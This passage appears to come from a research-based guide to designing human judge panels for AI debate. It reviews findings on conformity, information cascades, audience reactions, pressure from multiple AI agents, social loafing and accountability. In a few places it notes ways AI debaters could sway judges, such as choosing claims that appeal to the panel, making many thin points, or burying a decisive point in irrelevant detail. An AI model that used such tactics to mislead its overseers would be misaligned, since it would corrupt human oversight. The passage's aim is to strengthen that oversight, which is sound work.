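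In confidence-weighted voting, judges set their own weights, which can change from one debate to the next. Suppose three people have read the supersonic debate. Ana gives the ban statement a 90% chance of being true. Ben gives the research statement 65%, and Carla gives it 60%.

1. Turn each probability into odds. Ana's are 9 to 1 for the ban, Ben's 1.86 to 1 for research, and Carla's 1.5 to 1 for research.
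2. Multiply the odds of judges who are on the same side. Research has 1.86 × 1.5 = 2.79.
3. Divide the larger figure by the smaller. The result is 9/2.79, or about 3.2 to 1 for the ban, which is a probability of 76%.

(Adding the logarithms of the odds is the same calculation and leads to the weights above.) A simple majority would have chosen research, and so would adding the raw percentages, which gives research 125 and the ban 90. Adding percentages has this result because it gives a weight of 50 to someone who is only guessing. Carro and colleagues' scale avoids this problem because its zero means no confidence.

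The calculation assumes that the judges report their confidence accurately. If Ana is right only 60% of the time when she says 90%, her vote should count as odds of 1.5 to 1, and research should win. The calculation also assumes that each judge's confidence has a separate basis. Suppose three judges begin 80% sure of an answer because they once read the same bad article, and they learn nothing from the debate. Each reports odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives 64 to 1, which makes the panel 98% sure even though all three judges relied on the same article.

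### What confidence tracks

In the best-known experiment on sharing confidence, *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a faint target. Each person first answered alone. If they disagreed, they talked and gave a joint answer.

Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than the better of the two did alone, even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. When one partner saw much worse than the other, the pair did worse than its better member. Bahrami and colleagues explain both results with one formula. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two people's sensitivities (how reliably each detects a small difference), the pair's sensitivity is

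(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

Two equally sensitive partners gain 41% in sensitivity by judging together. If one partner has less than about 41% of the other's sensitivity, the pair does worse than its better member would alone. The pair does worse because people judge the strength of their evidence by their own standards, so someone with poor eyesight can feel as sure as someone with good eyesight, and the pair gives their confidence equal weight.

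Doctors' separate diagnoses follow a similar pattern. In *Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) combined doctors' diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. They found that the combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of the best doctor in a group only when the doctors were about equally accurate.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) then showed that the benefit did not require conversation. He paired people who had answered alone, without letting them talk, and took the more confident person's answer to each question. On most questions this beat the better member of the pair. But on questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the better member.

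Koriat's explanation is that confidence tracks how common an answer is, not whether it is true. People answering a question recall a few considerations from a stock they largely share with others. If those considerations nearly all point to the same answer, it comes easily and feels certain. The common answer is usually right, so confidence looks like a sign of knowledge. But when asked for the capital of Australia, many people immediately think of Sydney, and someone who chooses Canberra may hesitate because Sydney also comes to mind.

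In a 2015 paper, *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat found the same split when pairs actually talked. Talking improved their answers to questions that most individuals got right and worsened their answers to questions that most got wrong.

Confidence weighting therefore has the same weakness as a simple majority. It helps where most judges are right and does harm where most are wrong, and a mistaken majority's confidence does not reveal the error. Weighted voting gave the most accurate verdicts among Carro and colleagues' human panels, but a developer cannot tell from that result which debates belong to the minority that most judges get wrong. The developer also cannot assume that confidence will be equally informative everywhere, since it was a much better guide in Khan and colleagues' experiment than in Rahman and colleagues'.

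### Why a small panel can beat a large one

A panel usually judges a mixture of questions. Suppose 60% of debates are easy, and each judge gets these right 90% of the time. The other 40% contain a trap, and each judge gets these right only 40% of the time. Condorcet's formula applies to each group of debates separately, and the last column averages the two results.

| Number of judges | Right on easy debates | Right on hard debates | Right overall |
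| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 24.7% | 69.8% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 60.8% |

A panel of three judges does best, and a panel of 11 does slightly worse than a single judge. The first few judges provide nearly all the possible improvement on the easy debates. After that, each additional judge mainly makes the panel more likely to be wrong on the hard ones.

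Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2018) argue in *Smaller Crowds Outperform Larger Crowds and Individuals in Realistic Task Conditions* that a group of moderate size can be more accurate on average than either a single person or a large crowd when most questions are easy, a few are surprisingly hard, and the group doesn't know in advance which is which. They observe that real committees face this mix of questions and rarely have more than 30 or 40 members.

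Kao and Couzin (2014), who study collective behaviour in animals, reach a similar result in a different way in *Decision Accuracy in Complex Environments Is Often Maximized by Small Group Sizes*. In their models, individuals rely partly on a cue that everybody sees and partly on their own information. In a large group, the common cue can settle the vote almost every time, so the group is only as reliable as that cue. A small group is more erratic, and its members' own information sometimes overrides a misleading common cue. In a debate, the common cue might be that one side writes more fluently.

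These results come from models and depend on the mix of easy and hard debates. If only 10% of the debates in the example were hard, 11 judges would be right 92% of the time, compared with 91% for three judges and 85% for one. *Jury Theorems* gives a condition under which a larger panel of equally skilled judges never does worse. There must be at least as many questions on which judges are right 60% of the time as questions on which they are right 40% of the time, at least as many at 70% as at 30%, and so on. The example in the table doesn't meet this condition, because its easy questions are too easy to balance its hard ones.

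A developer choosing the size of a panel for AI debates would need to estimate how often most judges pick the wrong side. Practice debates with known answers could provide this estimate, but it might become inaccurate if debaters learn to choose claims that appeal to the panel.

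## Seeing what others think: conformity, cascades and audience reactions

The panel calculations so far assume that no judge knows how another has voted. On many real panels, judges can see each other's verdicts, as when committee members speak in turn, jurors raise their hands, or an online rating tool shows a running tally. A judge who sees other verdicts gains some evidence, since others may have noticed something she missed. But if she follows them, the organiser can no longer tell from her vote how she judged the debate herself.

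### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch published the best-known experiments on conformity in 1951 and 1956. He showed a group of male students one line and three others beside it, and each student said aloud which of the three was as long as the first. Only one student was a real participant. The other six to eight were confederates following Asch's instructions, and nearly all of them answered before the participant. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all named the same wrong line.

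People who did Asch's task alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer, his 123 participants were wrong 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in to the group, and some gave in almost every time.

Asch then varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had almost no effect, two produced errors in 13.6% of the critical rounds, and three produced errors in 31.8%. Larger majorities added little. When one confederate gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level. The dissenter did not have to be right, because errors also fell steeply when the dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. When Asch let a participant write his answers down while the others spoke, errors fell by about two thirds.

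A judge who disagrees with both colleagues on a panel of three has no ally, and a majority of two is enough to sway some people. When a panel of five splits three to two, each judge in the minority has an ally.

Bond and Smith combined 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries in a 1996 meta-analysis. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s but not disappeared. People conformed more when the majority was larger or the lines were harder to tell apart, and less when they saw the majority as belonging to a different group. A more recent experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, also found less conformity when the majority came from a different group, and 59% of its participants conformed at least once.

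In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each sat fifth in a row of six, with five confederates who gave the wrong answer on six of ten rounds. Participants were wrong on 33% of those six rounds, compared with an average of 25% across the 44 closest replications collected by Bond and Smith. The participants' error rate ranged from 10% to 47% across the six rounds.

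Half of the participants earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer. Their error rate was 25%, so a small payment weakened the group's influence without removing it. Paying judges of AI debates might not have the same effect. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman in which money cut conformity by about half on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. In an experiment by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer, and they chose it more often when correct answers earned money. Someone who badly wants to be right but is unsure of the answer has good reason to look at what others chose, and judges will be unsure in most debates worth putting to a panel.

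Franzen and Mader then put five yes-or-no political questions to the same groups. The confederates unanimously gave either one set of answers or the opposite set, chosen at random. When they said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The difference averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

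Franzen and Mader consider this astonishingly close to their result for the lines, but the two figures measure different things. Hardly anyone misjudges the lines without a misleading group, so the 33% is the effect of one unanimous group. The 38 points are the difference between two sets of people whom unanimous groups pushed in opposite directions. If the pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19% of the participants. We also can't tell how many of them changed their opinion and how many only said what the others had said. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which political attitudes stayed changed after people had met a unanimous opposing group, so some of Franzen and Mader's participants may well have changed their minds.

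### Taking others as evidence, or avoiding their disapproval

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard gave the two explanations for conformity their usual names in 1955. Informational influence means that people take others' answers as evidence about the world, and normative influence means that they go along to avoid disapproval or standing out.

Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction by giving 101 students Asch's line-judging task. Some sat face to face with confederates, as in Asch's experiment. Others sat in separate booths, pressed a button to answer, and saw lights that supposedly showed what the others had chosen. Nobody could tell who had given which answer, so a dissenter had little to fear. These participants made fewer errors than the face-to-face group but still more than people working alone, which suggests that both kinds of influence were present. Some groups were also told that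 the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. This gave each member a reason to be accurate but also made members answerable to one another, and conformity rose sharply.

In the version most useful to anyone who runs a panel, participants conformed much less when they wrote down their own answer before learning what the others had chosen, even if they knew that nobody would see the paper. The effect was weaker when they wrote on an erasable pad. Writing an answer down seems to commit people to it. The participants in Carro and colleagues' deliberation rooms had all recorded a verdict before they met, which may have made them less likely to conform too.

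Commitment can also do harm, because a judge who sticks to her first verdict will sometimes miss a correction from a colleague. An organiser can avoid this trade-off by keeping the verdicts judges give both before and after they see what others think. The first verdicts are independent even if other judges influence the second.

*Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that researchers have usually compared public answers from one group of people with private answers from another, so chance differences between the groups can obscure the result. Testing the same people both ways would be more sensitive. Writing an answer while everybody else speaks is also unusual, and may affect a person in ways other than changing her fear of disapproval.

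The two kinds of influence call for different remedies. Anonymous voting should remove most normative influence, but it doesn't reduce informational influence, because judges can still see the tally and reasonably treat it as evidence. Panels can go wrong in this way even when every member is sensible and nobody fears disapproval.

### Information cascades

Suppose several judges read the debate about supersonic airliners, then vote aloud one after another. The two answers were equally likely at the start, each judge's own reading is right two times in three, and the readings are independent. Everyone knows all this, and each judge votes for the answer she thinks more likely.

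1. The first judge's reading favours the research statement, so she votes for it. The others can infer her reading from her vote, which makes the odds 2 to 1 for research.
2. The second judge's reading also favours research. The odds are now 4 to 1, and he votes for research too. (Had his reading favoured the ban, the two readings would have cancelled out. Assume that a judge who is left with even odds votes for her or his own reading.)
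3. The third judge's reading favours the ban. Her own reading counts 2 to 1 for the ban, but the two earlier votes count 4 to 1 for research. Dividing 4 by 2 leaves 2 to 1 for research, so she votes for research against her own reading.
4. The fourth judge realises that the third would have voted for research whatever her own reading was. Her vote therefore tells him nothing. He faces the same 4 to 1 as she did, and he also votes for research.

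Every later judge is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. Fifty people may vote for research, but only the first two votes contain any information, and in this example both are wrong.

Under these rules, a cascade begins once one answer leads by two votes. The first two judges are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two. A cascade is therefore right four times out of five. The table compares this with secret voting by equally good judges.

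| Number of judges | Majority right, separate votes | Majority right, votes aloud in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 77.4% |
| 11 | 87.8% | 79.8% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

Three judges who vote aloud in turn reach a majority verdict as accurate as if they had voted separately. The third judge ignores her own reading only when the first two agree, and those two already form a majority. But a unanimous vote is weaker evidence when the judges vote aloud. If each judge alone is right two times in three, three separate votes for the same answer give odds of 8 to 1 (89%) that it is correct, while three votes aloud give only 4 to 1 (80%). A developer who trains only on unanimous verdicts would be overconfident in them if they treated votes cast aloud as separate.

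Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in the laboratory in 1997. They used two urns, the first holding two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the second holding one *a* and two *b*, and chose one urn at random. Six people in turn drew a ball from it in private, put it back, and announced which urn they thought it came from. Each earned $2 for a correct guess. As in the example, a draw suggested the right urn two times in three. When the draws made a cascade possible, one formed about 70% of the time.

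People follow others less than they should according to the calculation. Weizsäcker (2010) combined the data from 13 experiments of this kind. When earlier choices gave people good reason to go against their own information, most still followed their own information. They typically switched only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. This cost them money but helped the people who chose after them, because a choice is more useful to others when it reflects the chooser's own information.

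Frey and van de Rijt (2021) found the same conflict between individual and group accuracy when they asked people factual questions with two possible answers. People who could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer were right more often than people who could not, but the majority in their groups was wrong more often. When more people answered in turn, groups eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on difficult ones.

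Rewards can make cascades more likely. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the urn experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, modelled on proceedings where people have an incentive to report what others report. They observed substantial cascades. A developer could create the same incentive by accident, for example by showing judges a tally and paying them for agreeing with their colleagues.

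### Estimates and votes respond differently

Many experiments on social influence ask for a number instead of a choice between two answers. Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as how long the Swiss-Italian border is. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds, some saw no one else's estimates, some saw the average of the other estimates in their group of 12, and some saw every estimate.

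When people saw what others had said, their estimates drew closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. The truth was also less likely to lie near the middle of the narrower range of answers. People still became more confident. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have told that the group's agreement came from copying.

Farrell replied in the same year that individuals in this experiment had benefited. Both sides could be right because of an identity that Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, take from the social scientist Scott Page. If *N* people make estimates *x*ᵢ of a true value *θ*, and their average is *x̄*, then

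(*x̄* − *θ*)² = (1/*N*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *θ*)² − (1/*N*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

The left side, the error of the average, equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The average individual error is 967 and the diversity is 867. If all three move to 110, diversity falls to zero and the average individual error falls from 967 to 100, but the group's error stays at 100.

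In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions more accurately after seeing the others' estimates. On a scale of 0 to 100, their median error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0, and then to 9.8. Zhi Da and Xing Huang found that seeing others' forecasts made the group's average less accurate on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. According to Olin (2019), the business school where Huang worked, the average forecast beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time when users could not see one another's forecasts, and nearly 57% of the time when they could.

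Influence can also improve the group's answer. Becker and colleagues review experiments in which it did, and conclude that this is likely when people first form opinions separately and then influence one another about equally. One reason may be that people who are nearly right tend to revise less, which draws the average towards them. If everyone listens to one prominent person instead, the result depends heavily on whether that person is right.

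The effect of social influence also depends on the group's initial estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people. They found that the pattern of who influences whom interacts with the spread of the first estimates, so neither predicts the result alone. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that when most of a group has the same bias, people who see one another's estimates tend to cluster more tightly around the wrong value. It proposes accounting for differences in individuals' resistance to influence instead of weighting every estimate equally.

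These results are encouraging for groups that estimate numbers, but an AI debate usually ends in a choice between two answers. Becker and colleagues argue that influence works differently for such choices. People estimating a distance can settle on a number between their estimates, but they can't split a vote between two statements, so a group that converges has to converge on one of them.

A group whose members see each other's votes usually converges on the answer that already leads. In Becker and colleagues' model, the probability that someone who sees the votes changes sides depends on whether they are in the minority or the majority. If 100 judges split 60 to 40, and 20% of the minority and 5% of the majority switch, eight people join the majority and three leave it, so the split becomes 65 to 35. With a 60 to 40 split, the majority grows whenever its members are less than two-thirds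 as likely to switch as members of the minority, whether or not the majority is right.

Having people exchange numbers before they vote, a natural remedy, can also fail. Becker and colleagues give the example of a firm that must buy a database for $100,000 or build its own. Building would cost less, so it is the right choice. At first the managers' average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and six out of ten vote to buy. After they exchange estimates, the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the truth. But two managers whose estimates were just under $100,000 have moved towards the average and now estimate more than $100,000, so eight out of ten vote to buy.

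Someone who moves towards the average can cross the dividing line only towards the side the average is on. The same would hold if judges shared their probabilities before voting on a debate. Suppose five judges give the true answer probabilities of 45%, 45%, 40%, 95% and 90%. Three of them would vote against it, but the average is 63%, so if everyone moves far enough towards the average, all five will vote for the truth. With probabilities of 45%, 45%, 40%, 55% and 55%, the average is 48%, and the two judges who were right could switch to the wrong answer. In either case, the organiser could have got the same verdict by averaging the original probabilities, without showing them to the judges.

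Becker and colleagues tested their argument with a new experiment and data from three earlier ones. When a group began with a wrong majority, that majority tended to grow after people exchanged information, which made the wrong verdict look better supported. They advise people who must decide by voting to vote independently, and say social learning is better suited to groups that can decide in some other way.

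### Watching a debate with an audience

Experiments using televised election debates come closest to the situation of a judge who hears two sides while knowing what others think. Unlike the line and urn experiments, they include people arguing a case.

Fein, Goethals and Kugler (2007) reported four experiments in *Social Influence on Political Judgments*. In the first two, some participants watched a presidential debate as broadcast. Others saw it without the candidates' best one-liners, or with the one-liners but without the audience's reaction to them. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the one-liners from the effect of the audience's reaction.

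The third experiment used the second 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Students watched excerpts in groups of 15 to 20, turning a dial to show their opinion. A line on the screen supposedly showed the group's average, but the researchers had programmed it in advance. Students who saw a line that favoured Reagan rated his performance above Mondale's, and those who saw a line that favoured Mondale rated Mondale's higher. In the fourth experiment, confederates in the room reacted during the last debate of a campaign that was still under way.

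Audience reactions produced large shifts in all four experiments. Fein and colleagues attribute these shifts mainly to informational influence. In their view, a presidential debate gives viewers a lot of material but no clear way to tell who did better, so other people's reactions help them decide.

Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, saw several weaknesses in the Reagan experiment. The debate was years old, the students could not vote for either man, and turning a dial may have drawn their attention to the line. So on 29 April 2010, a week before the British election, they showed the final party leaders' debate live to 150 students, 75 in each of two lecture theatres. The students thought they were taking part in a study of memory.

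A moving line, known as the worm, ran across the picture. British broadcasters had used similar lines to show the reactions of a few undecided voters, but in this experiment one of the researchers controlled the line from his office. In one theatre it was biased towards the prime minister, Gordon Brown. It rose 25% more steeply and fell 25% less steeply while he spoke, and the reverse applied when the other leaders spoke. In the second theatre the line was biased in the same way towards Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats. Afterwards the students said who had won, leaving their party preferences aside.

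| Named as winner | Line favoured Brown | Line favoured Clegg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| Cameron | 13% | 4% |

Brown's share differed by 38 percentage points between the theatres and Clegg's by 44. By a rough statistical measure, the direction of the line accounted for about 24% of the variation in the answers. David Cameron, whom neither line favoured, did badly in both theatres, although he came first in larger polls. Davis and colleagues also asked 61 other students at the same university who had watched the debate elsewhere, and their answers were spread much more evenly among the three leaders.

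Prior opinion still mattered more than the line. Of the 48 students who had preferred Clegg beforehand, 75% thought he won. But the line had an effect even after the researchers allowed for earlier preferences, and even among students who said they disagreed with it. Only 13% of students were sure someone had tampered with the line, and leaving out the suspicious students did not change the pattern. Students' later memory of whom the line had favoured did not explain its effect either. Showing judges a tally and telling them to disregard it would therefore probably do little good.

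Each version of the line was tested in only one theatre, where the students sat together. If a few people in one room laughed or groaned at Brown, their neighbours would have heard them, so the 75 verdicts in that room would not have been fully independent. This could have made the difference between the theatres larger or smaller than the line alone would have. But the differences are so large, and fit so well with Fein and colleagues' results, that audience reactions seem unlikely to explain them entirely.

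An audience's disapproval may influence people more than its approval. Davis and colleagues describe a German experiment in which people watched singers in a television talent contest while a line supposedly showed how an earlier audience had responded. Viewers gave lower ratings when the line was negative than when it was neutral, but a positive line did not raise their ratings.

Viewers can also absorb other people's opinions before a debate begins. Kugler and Goethals (2008), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating*, report that news stories predicting how a candidate would perform changed how viewers rated the performance. People who enjoy thinking hard responded to stories that gave a reason why an apparent weakness might help the candidate, but not to a bare prediction that he would do well. Other people showed the opposite pattern. A careful judge can therefore be influenced too,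 although it may take a better argument.

These experiments measured who participants thought had won, not who was right, so they apply most directly to AI debates in which the judge has to say who argued better. A judge who has to say which answer is correct can check a quotation or follow a calculation, which might give her firmer evidence. But she will still be unsure in many debates, and a count of earlier verdicts on the screen would then influence her as the moving line influenced participants.

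### When the other voices are AI agents

A human judge may soon see the opinions of AI systems as well as those of other people. A developer could add AI judges to a panel because they are cheap, or give each person several AI assistants that comment on the debate. Whether a majority of machines influences people as a human majority does depends partly on whether people see the machines as a group.

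In 2018, Vollmer, Read, Trippas and Belpaeme repeated Asch's experiment with small humanoid robots as the confederates. Adults conformed to a human majority but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots, and their accuracy fell from 87% alone to 75% with the robots present. But those robots did little more than name a line, while current AI models can hold a conversation.

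In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), just over 90 adults each discussed two questions with one, three or five AI agents: whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads, and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. The agents took the person's side on one question and opposed it on the other. They used prepared arguments, and OpenAI's GPT-4 generated their short replies. A single agent presented the same arguments that three or five agents divided among themselves, so only the number of apparent speakers changed.

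When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who heard the same case from one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some participants reacted against them. But when the agents agreed with people, five agents made their views more extreme by 0.58 points and three agents by 0.13 points.

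The questionnaires suggest that the reason was mainly normative. People who faced five agents reported feeling more strongly that they had to agree than people who faced one. When asked directly whether they had felt pressure, 3% said yes after talking to one agent, 12% after three and 20% after five. One participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". But people did not report learning more from several agents than from one, or finding the arguments more convincing. Song and colleagues suggest that people think of AI agents as drawing on the same system or data, so a second agent with the same opinion seems only to repeat the first.

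This is a single small experiment, and the number of agents significantly affected opinions about video games but not about self-driving cars. In the three-agent condition, a host agent also announced that the agents all agreed, which may have embarrassed people more than the agreement itself. The people who met five agents were on average about seven years younger than the others, and younger people in that condition reported more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference. People's reports of their own reasons are also weak evidence. In Davis and colleagues' study, the line swayed even students who said they disagreed with it.

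If people really do give extra copies of an AI model no extra weight as evidence, they are being sensible. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes, and nine copies of the same model would probably be worth less. But the pressure to agree seems to grow with the number of agents even when the evidence does not. A person who reads that nine AI judges all chose the other answer might know that they count as only one or two opinions and still hesitate to disagree alone. The organiser could prevent this by recording her verdict before showing her the AI judges' verdicts.

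## Sharing responsibility: how effort and accountability change the reading of arguments

A judge who records her verdict before seeing anyone else's can't copy theirs, but she usually knows that other people are judging the same debate. That alone may make her read less carefully, because if ten others will also vote, her mistake probably won't change the result.

Psychologists call this drop in individual effort social loafing, a name that comes from *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979). In the first experiment, students were asked to clap and shout as loudly as they could, and each made less noise in a group than alone. Part of the loss could have been poor coordination, since people in a group don't all shout at the same instant. So in a second experiment, students wore blindfolds and headphones, and sometimes shouted alone while believing that others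 were shouting too. They reached 82% of their solo level when they thought one other person was shouting, and 74% when they thought five were.

Independent voting puts judges in much the same position as those students.

### One reader, or one of ten

Richard Petty, Stephen Harkins and Kipling Williams tested whether people also loaf when they read. In an experiment published in 1980, they asked undergraduates to give feedback on an editorial, supposedly by a journalism student. It argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject. Some participants believed they were the only evaluator, and others believed they were one of ten. The editorial came in three versions, with strong arguments, weak arguments, or a mixture.

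People who evaluated the editorials alone rated the strong one higher and the weak one lower than people who shared the job did. Sharing the job therefore brought ratings of good and bad arguments closer together, rather than making people kinder or harsher overall.

This is probably because readers have to think to see that an argument is bad. In other experiments on the same proposal, one of the weak arguments was that a friend of the author's had taken such an examination and now had a prestigious job. A reader who thinks about this will notice that one friend's success proves very little and rate the editorial lower, while a reader who skims notices only that there was another argument in favour. Skimming also makes strong arguments less persuasive, because their merit takes some thought to see too.

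Petty and Cacioppo (1986) made this part of a general theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the arguments in a message. It depends on motivation, which personal responsibility can increase, and on ability, which distraction can reduce. When either falls, the quality of the arguments matters less and peripheral cues matter more. Peripheral cues are features that people can react to without examining the arguments, such as an expert source or the number of points.

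Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had shown this trade-off in 1981, again with the examination proposal. Students who thought the examination might begin the following year based their opinions mainly on the quality of the arguments. Those who thought it was ten years away paid more attention to whether the proposal came from a commission led by a Princeton professor or from a high-school class.

A judge who skims an AI debate would see less difference between the better case and the worse one. Her verdict would then depend more on what she already believed and on how the debaters write. A debater can make many thin points even in a 100-word turn.

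Careful reading can still lead to a wrong verdict. In these experiments, a "strong" argument is one that people mostly agree with after thinking about it, but it may not be true. Petty and Cacioppo also allow for biased elaboration, where a person's initial attitude guides her thinking, so a judge who works harder may just find more reasons for what she already believed. Loafing therefore reduces accuracy only to the extent that the right side usually has the better arguments and the judge is willing to be persuaded by them.

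### How well the finding holds up

Weldon and Gargano (1985), in *Cognitive effort in additive task groups*, found a similar effect when people had to combine several pieces of information to judge each item. In their second experiment, with 41 participants, sole judges used more of the available information than people who shared the task. A linear model, which gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds them up, also predicted the sole judges' answers better. This suggests that they applied their own standards more consistently. But using more information does not guarantee a correct judgement, especially in a debate, where some of the information is there to mislead.

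The evidence is mixed for the broader claim that motivated readers respond more to argument quality. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found that argument quality mattered more to people who enjoy thinking hard. Many Labs 3, a large replication project published in 2016, did not find this difference. In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu found it with a procedure closer to the original, but not with the one Many Labs 3 had used. These studies compared people with different personalities, not people with sole and shared responsibility, but they suggest that the effect depends on the materials, so developers shouldn't assume it will be the same size in AI debates.

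In a 2023 experiment, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had supposedly checked first. Late in the task the robot missed five defects. People working with the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while people working alone found 4.2. The two groups spent about as long on the task and inspected about as much of each board, so the people working with the robot seem to have looked less attentively. If judges of AI debates also read less attentively when they share the work, recording their reading times would not reveal it.

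Loafing may be only part of the explanation. The robot had been reliable until then, so its partners had good reason to trust it. Judges on a panel may likewise put in less effort because they trust their colleagues.

### When people keep working

Karau and Williams combined 78 studies of social loafing in a 1993 meta-analysis. On average, people working collectively exerted 0.44 standard deviations less effort than people working alone. If effort follows a bell curve, about 67% of people working alone try harder than the average person in a group.

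The average effect varied widely between situations. Loafing tended to disappear when someone could evaluate each member's contribution. It was weaker when the task mattered to people and stronger in larger groups. People also kept working when they expected their colleagues to do badly. Karau and Williams explain these results by proposing that people work hard in a group if they expect their own effort to affect an outcome they care about.

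Each judge's contribution to a panel should be easy to evaluate, because the software stores every verdict. But the judges must also know that someone will look at their individual records. Paid annotators, who label data for AI developers, often work under such a system. Several people label the same item, which invites loafing, but many companies also mix in items with known answers and drop annotators who get them wrong. This probably encourages effort as long as annotators can't tell which items are tests.

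Giving each person a separate job can also reduce loafing. In 1982 Harkins and Petty had people watch a screen for brief signals. Participants loafed when they shared responsibility for the same part of the screen, but not when each had a different part, even if nobody could identify their individual scores. A panel could divide its work similarly, with one judge checking the quotations and another the calculations. But then nobody would catch what the assigned judge missed, and catching individual slips is one of the main reasons to have a panel.

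Even a conscientious judge has less reason to work hard on a large panel. Her vote decides a majority verdict only if the others are evenly split. If each of the others is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they split evenly in 42% of debates on a panel of three, 26% on a panel of five, and 10% on a panel of 11. An extra half hour of reading is therefore much less likely to change the verdict of a large panel than of a small one. Mukhopadhaya used similar reasoning in 2003 to show that a larger jury can reach worse decisions when following the trial closely takes effort and each juror hopes the others will do it.

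### Having to explain the verdict

A developer could counter loafing by making judges accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their verdicts to someone. The effect depends on who will hear the justification.

In an experiment published in 1983, Philip Tetlock asked people about affirmative action, capital punishment and defence spending. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to defend them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they did not know. People who knew their audience's views shifted their stated opinions towards those views. People who expected to defend their answers but did not know their audience's views gave more complex answers, which considered the issue from several sides and anticipated objections. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises Tetlock's explanation, which assumes that people generally want the approval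 of those they answer to. People who know what will win that approval can simply say it, while those who don't know have to prepare for several possible critics.

In a second experiment from the same year, Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case and varied its order. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whichever side they read first. This bias disappeared among people who were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. It remained among those told only afterwards, presumably because they had already read the evidence carelessly.

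Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged, or makes it worse. They concluded that it is most likely to make people think more carefully and self-critically when they learn of it before forming an opinion, and when their audience

- has views they do not know,
- is interested in accuracy,
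- cares how they reached the judgement, not which judgement they reached,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who learn that they must justify a view after they have committed to it tend to defend it rather than reconsider it. If judges are advised to write down a verdict before they see anyone else's, the organiser should therefore tell them before they start reading that they will have to explain it. Otherwise, they may end up defending what they wrote.

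Professionals also tailor what they say to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A judge employed by an AI company might do the same if she knew which answer her manager expected. A reviewer who asks a judge for her reasons should therefore keep his own verdict to himself and not seem more pleased with one answer than the other.

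Making people justify their judgments can even lower accuracy. In 1989 Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from information such as how many hours a week they studied. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the students, people gave the useful information less weight, especially those who had to justify their predictions. Accountable people apparently tried to use everything they were given. In an AI debate, this might help a debater who surrounds the opponent's decisive point with irrelevant details.

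### How loafing changes the panel calculation

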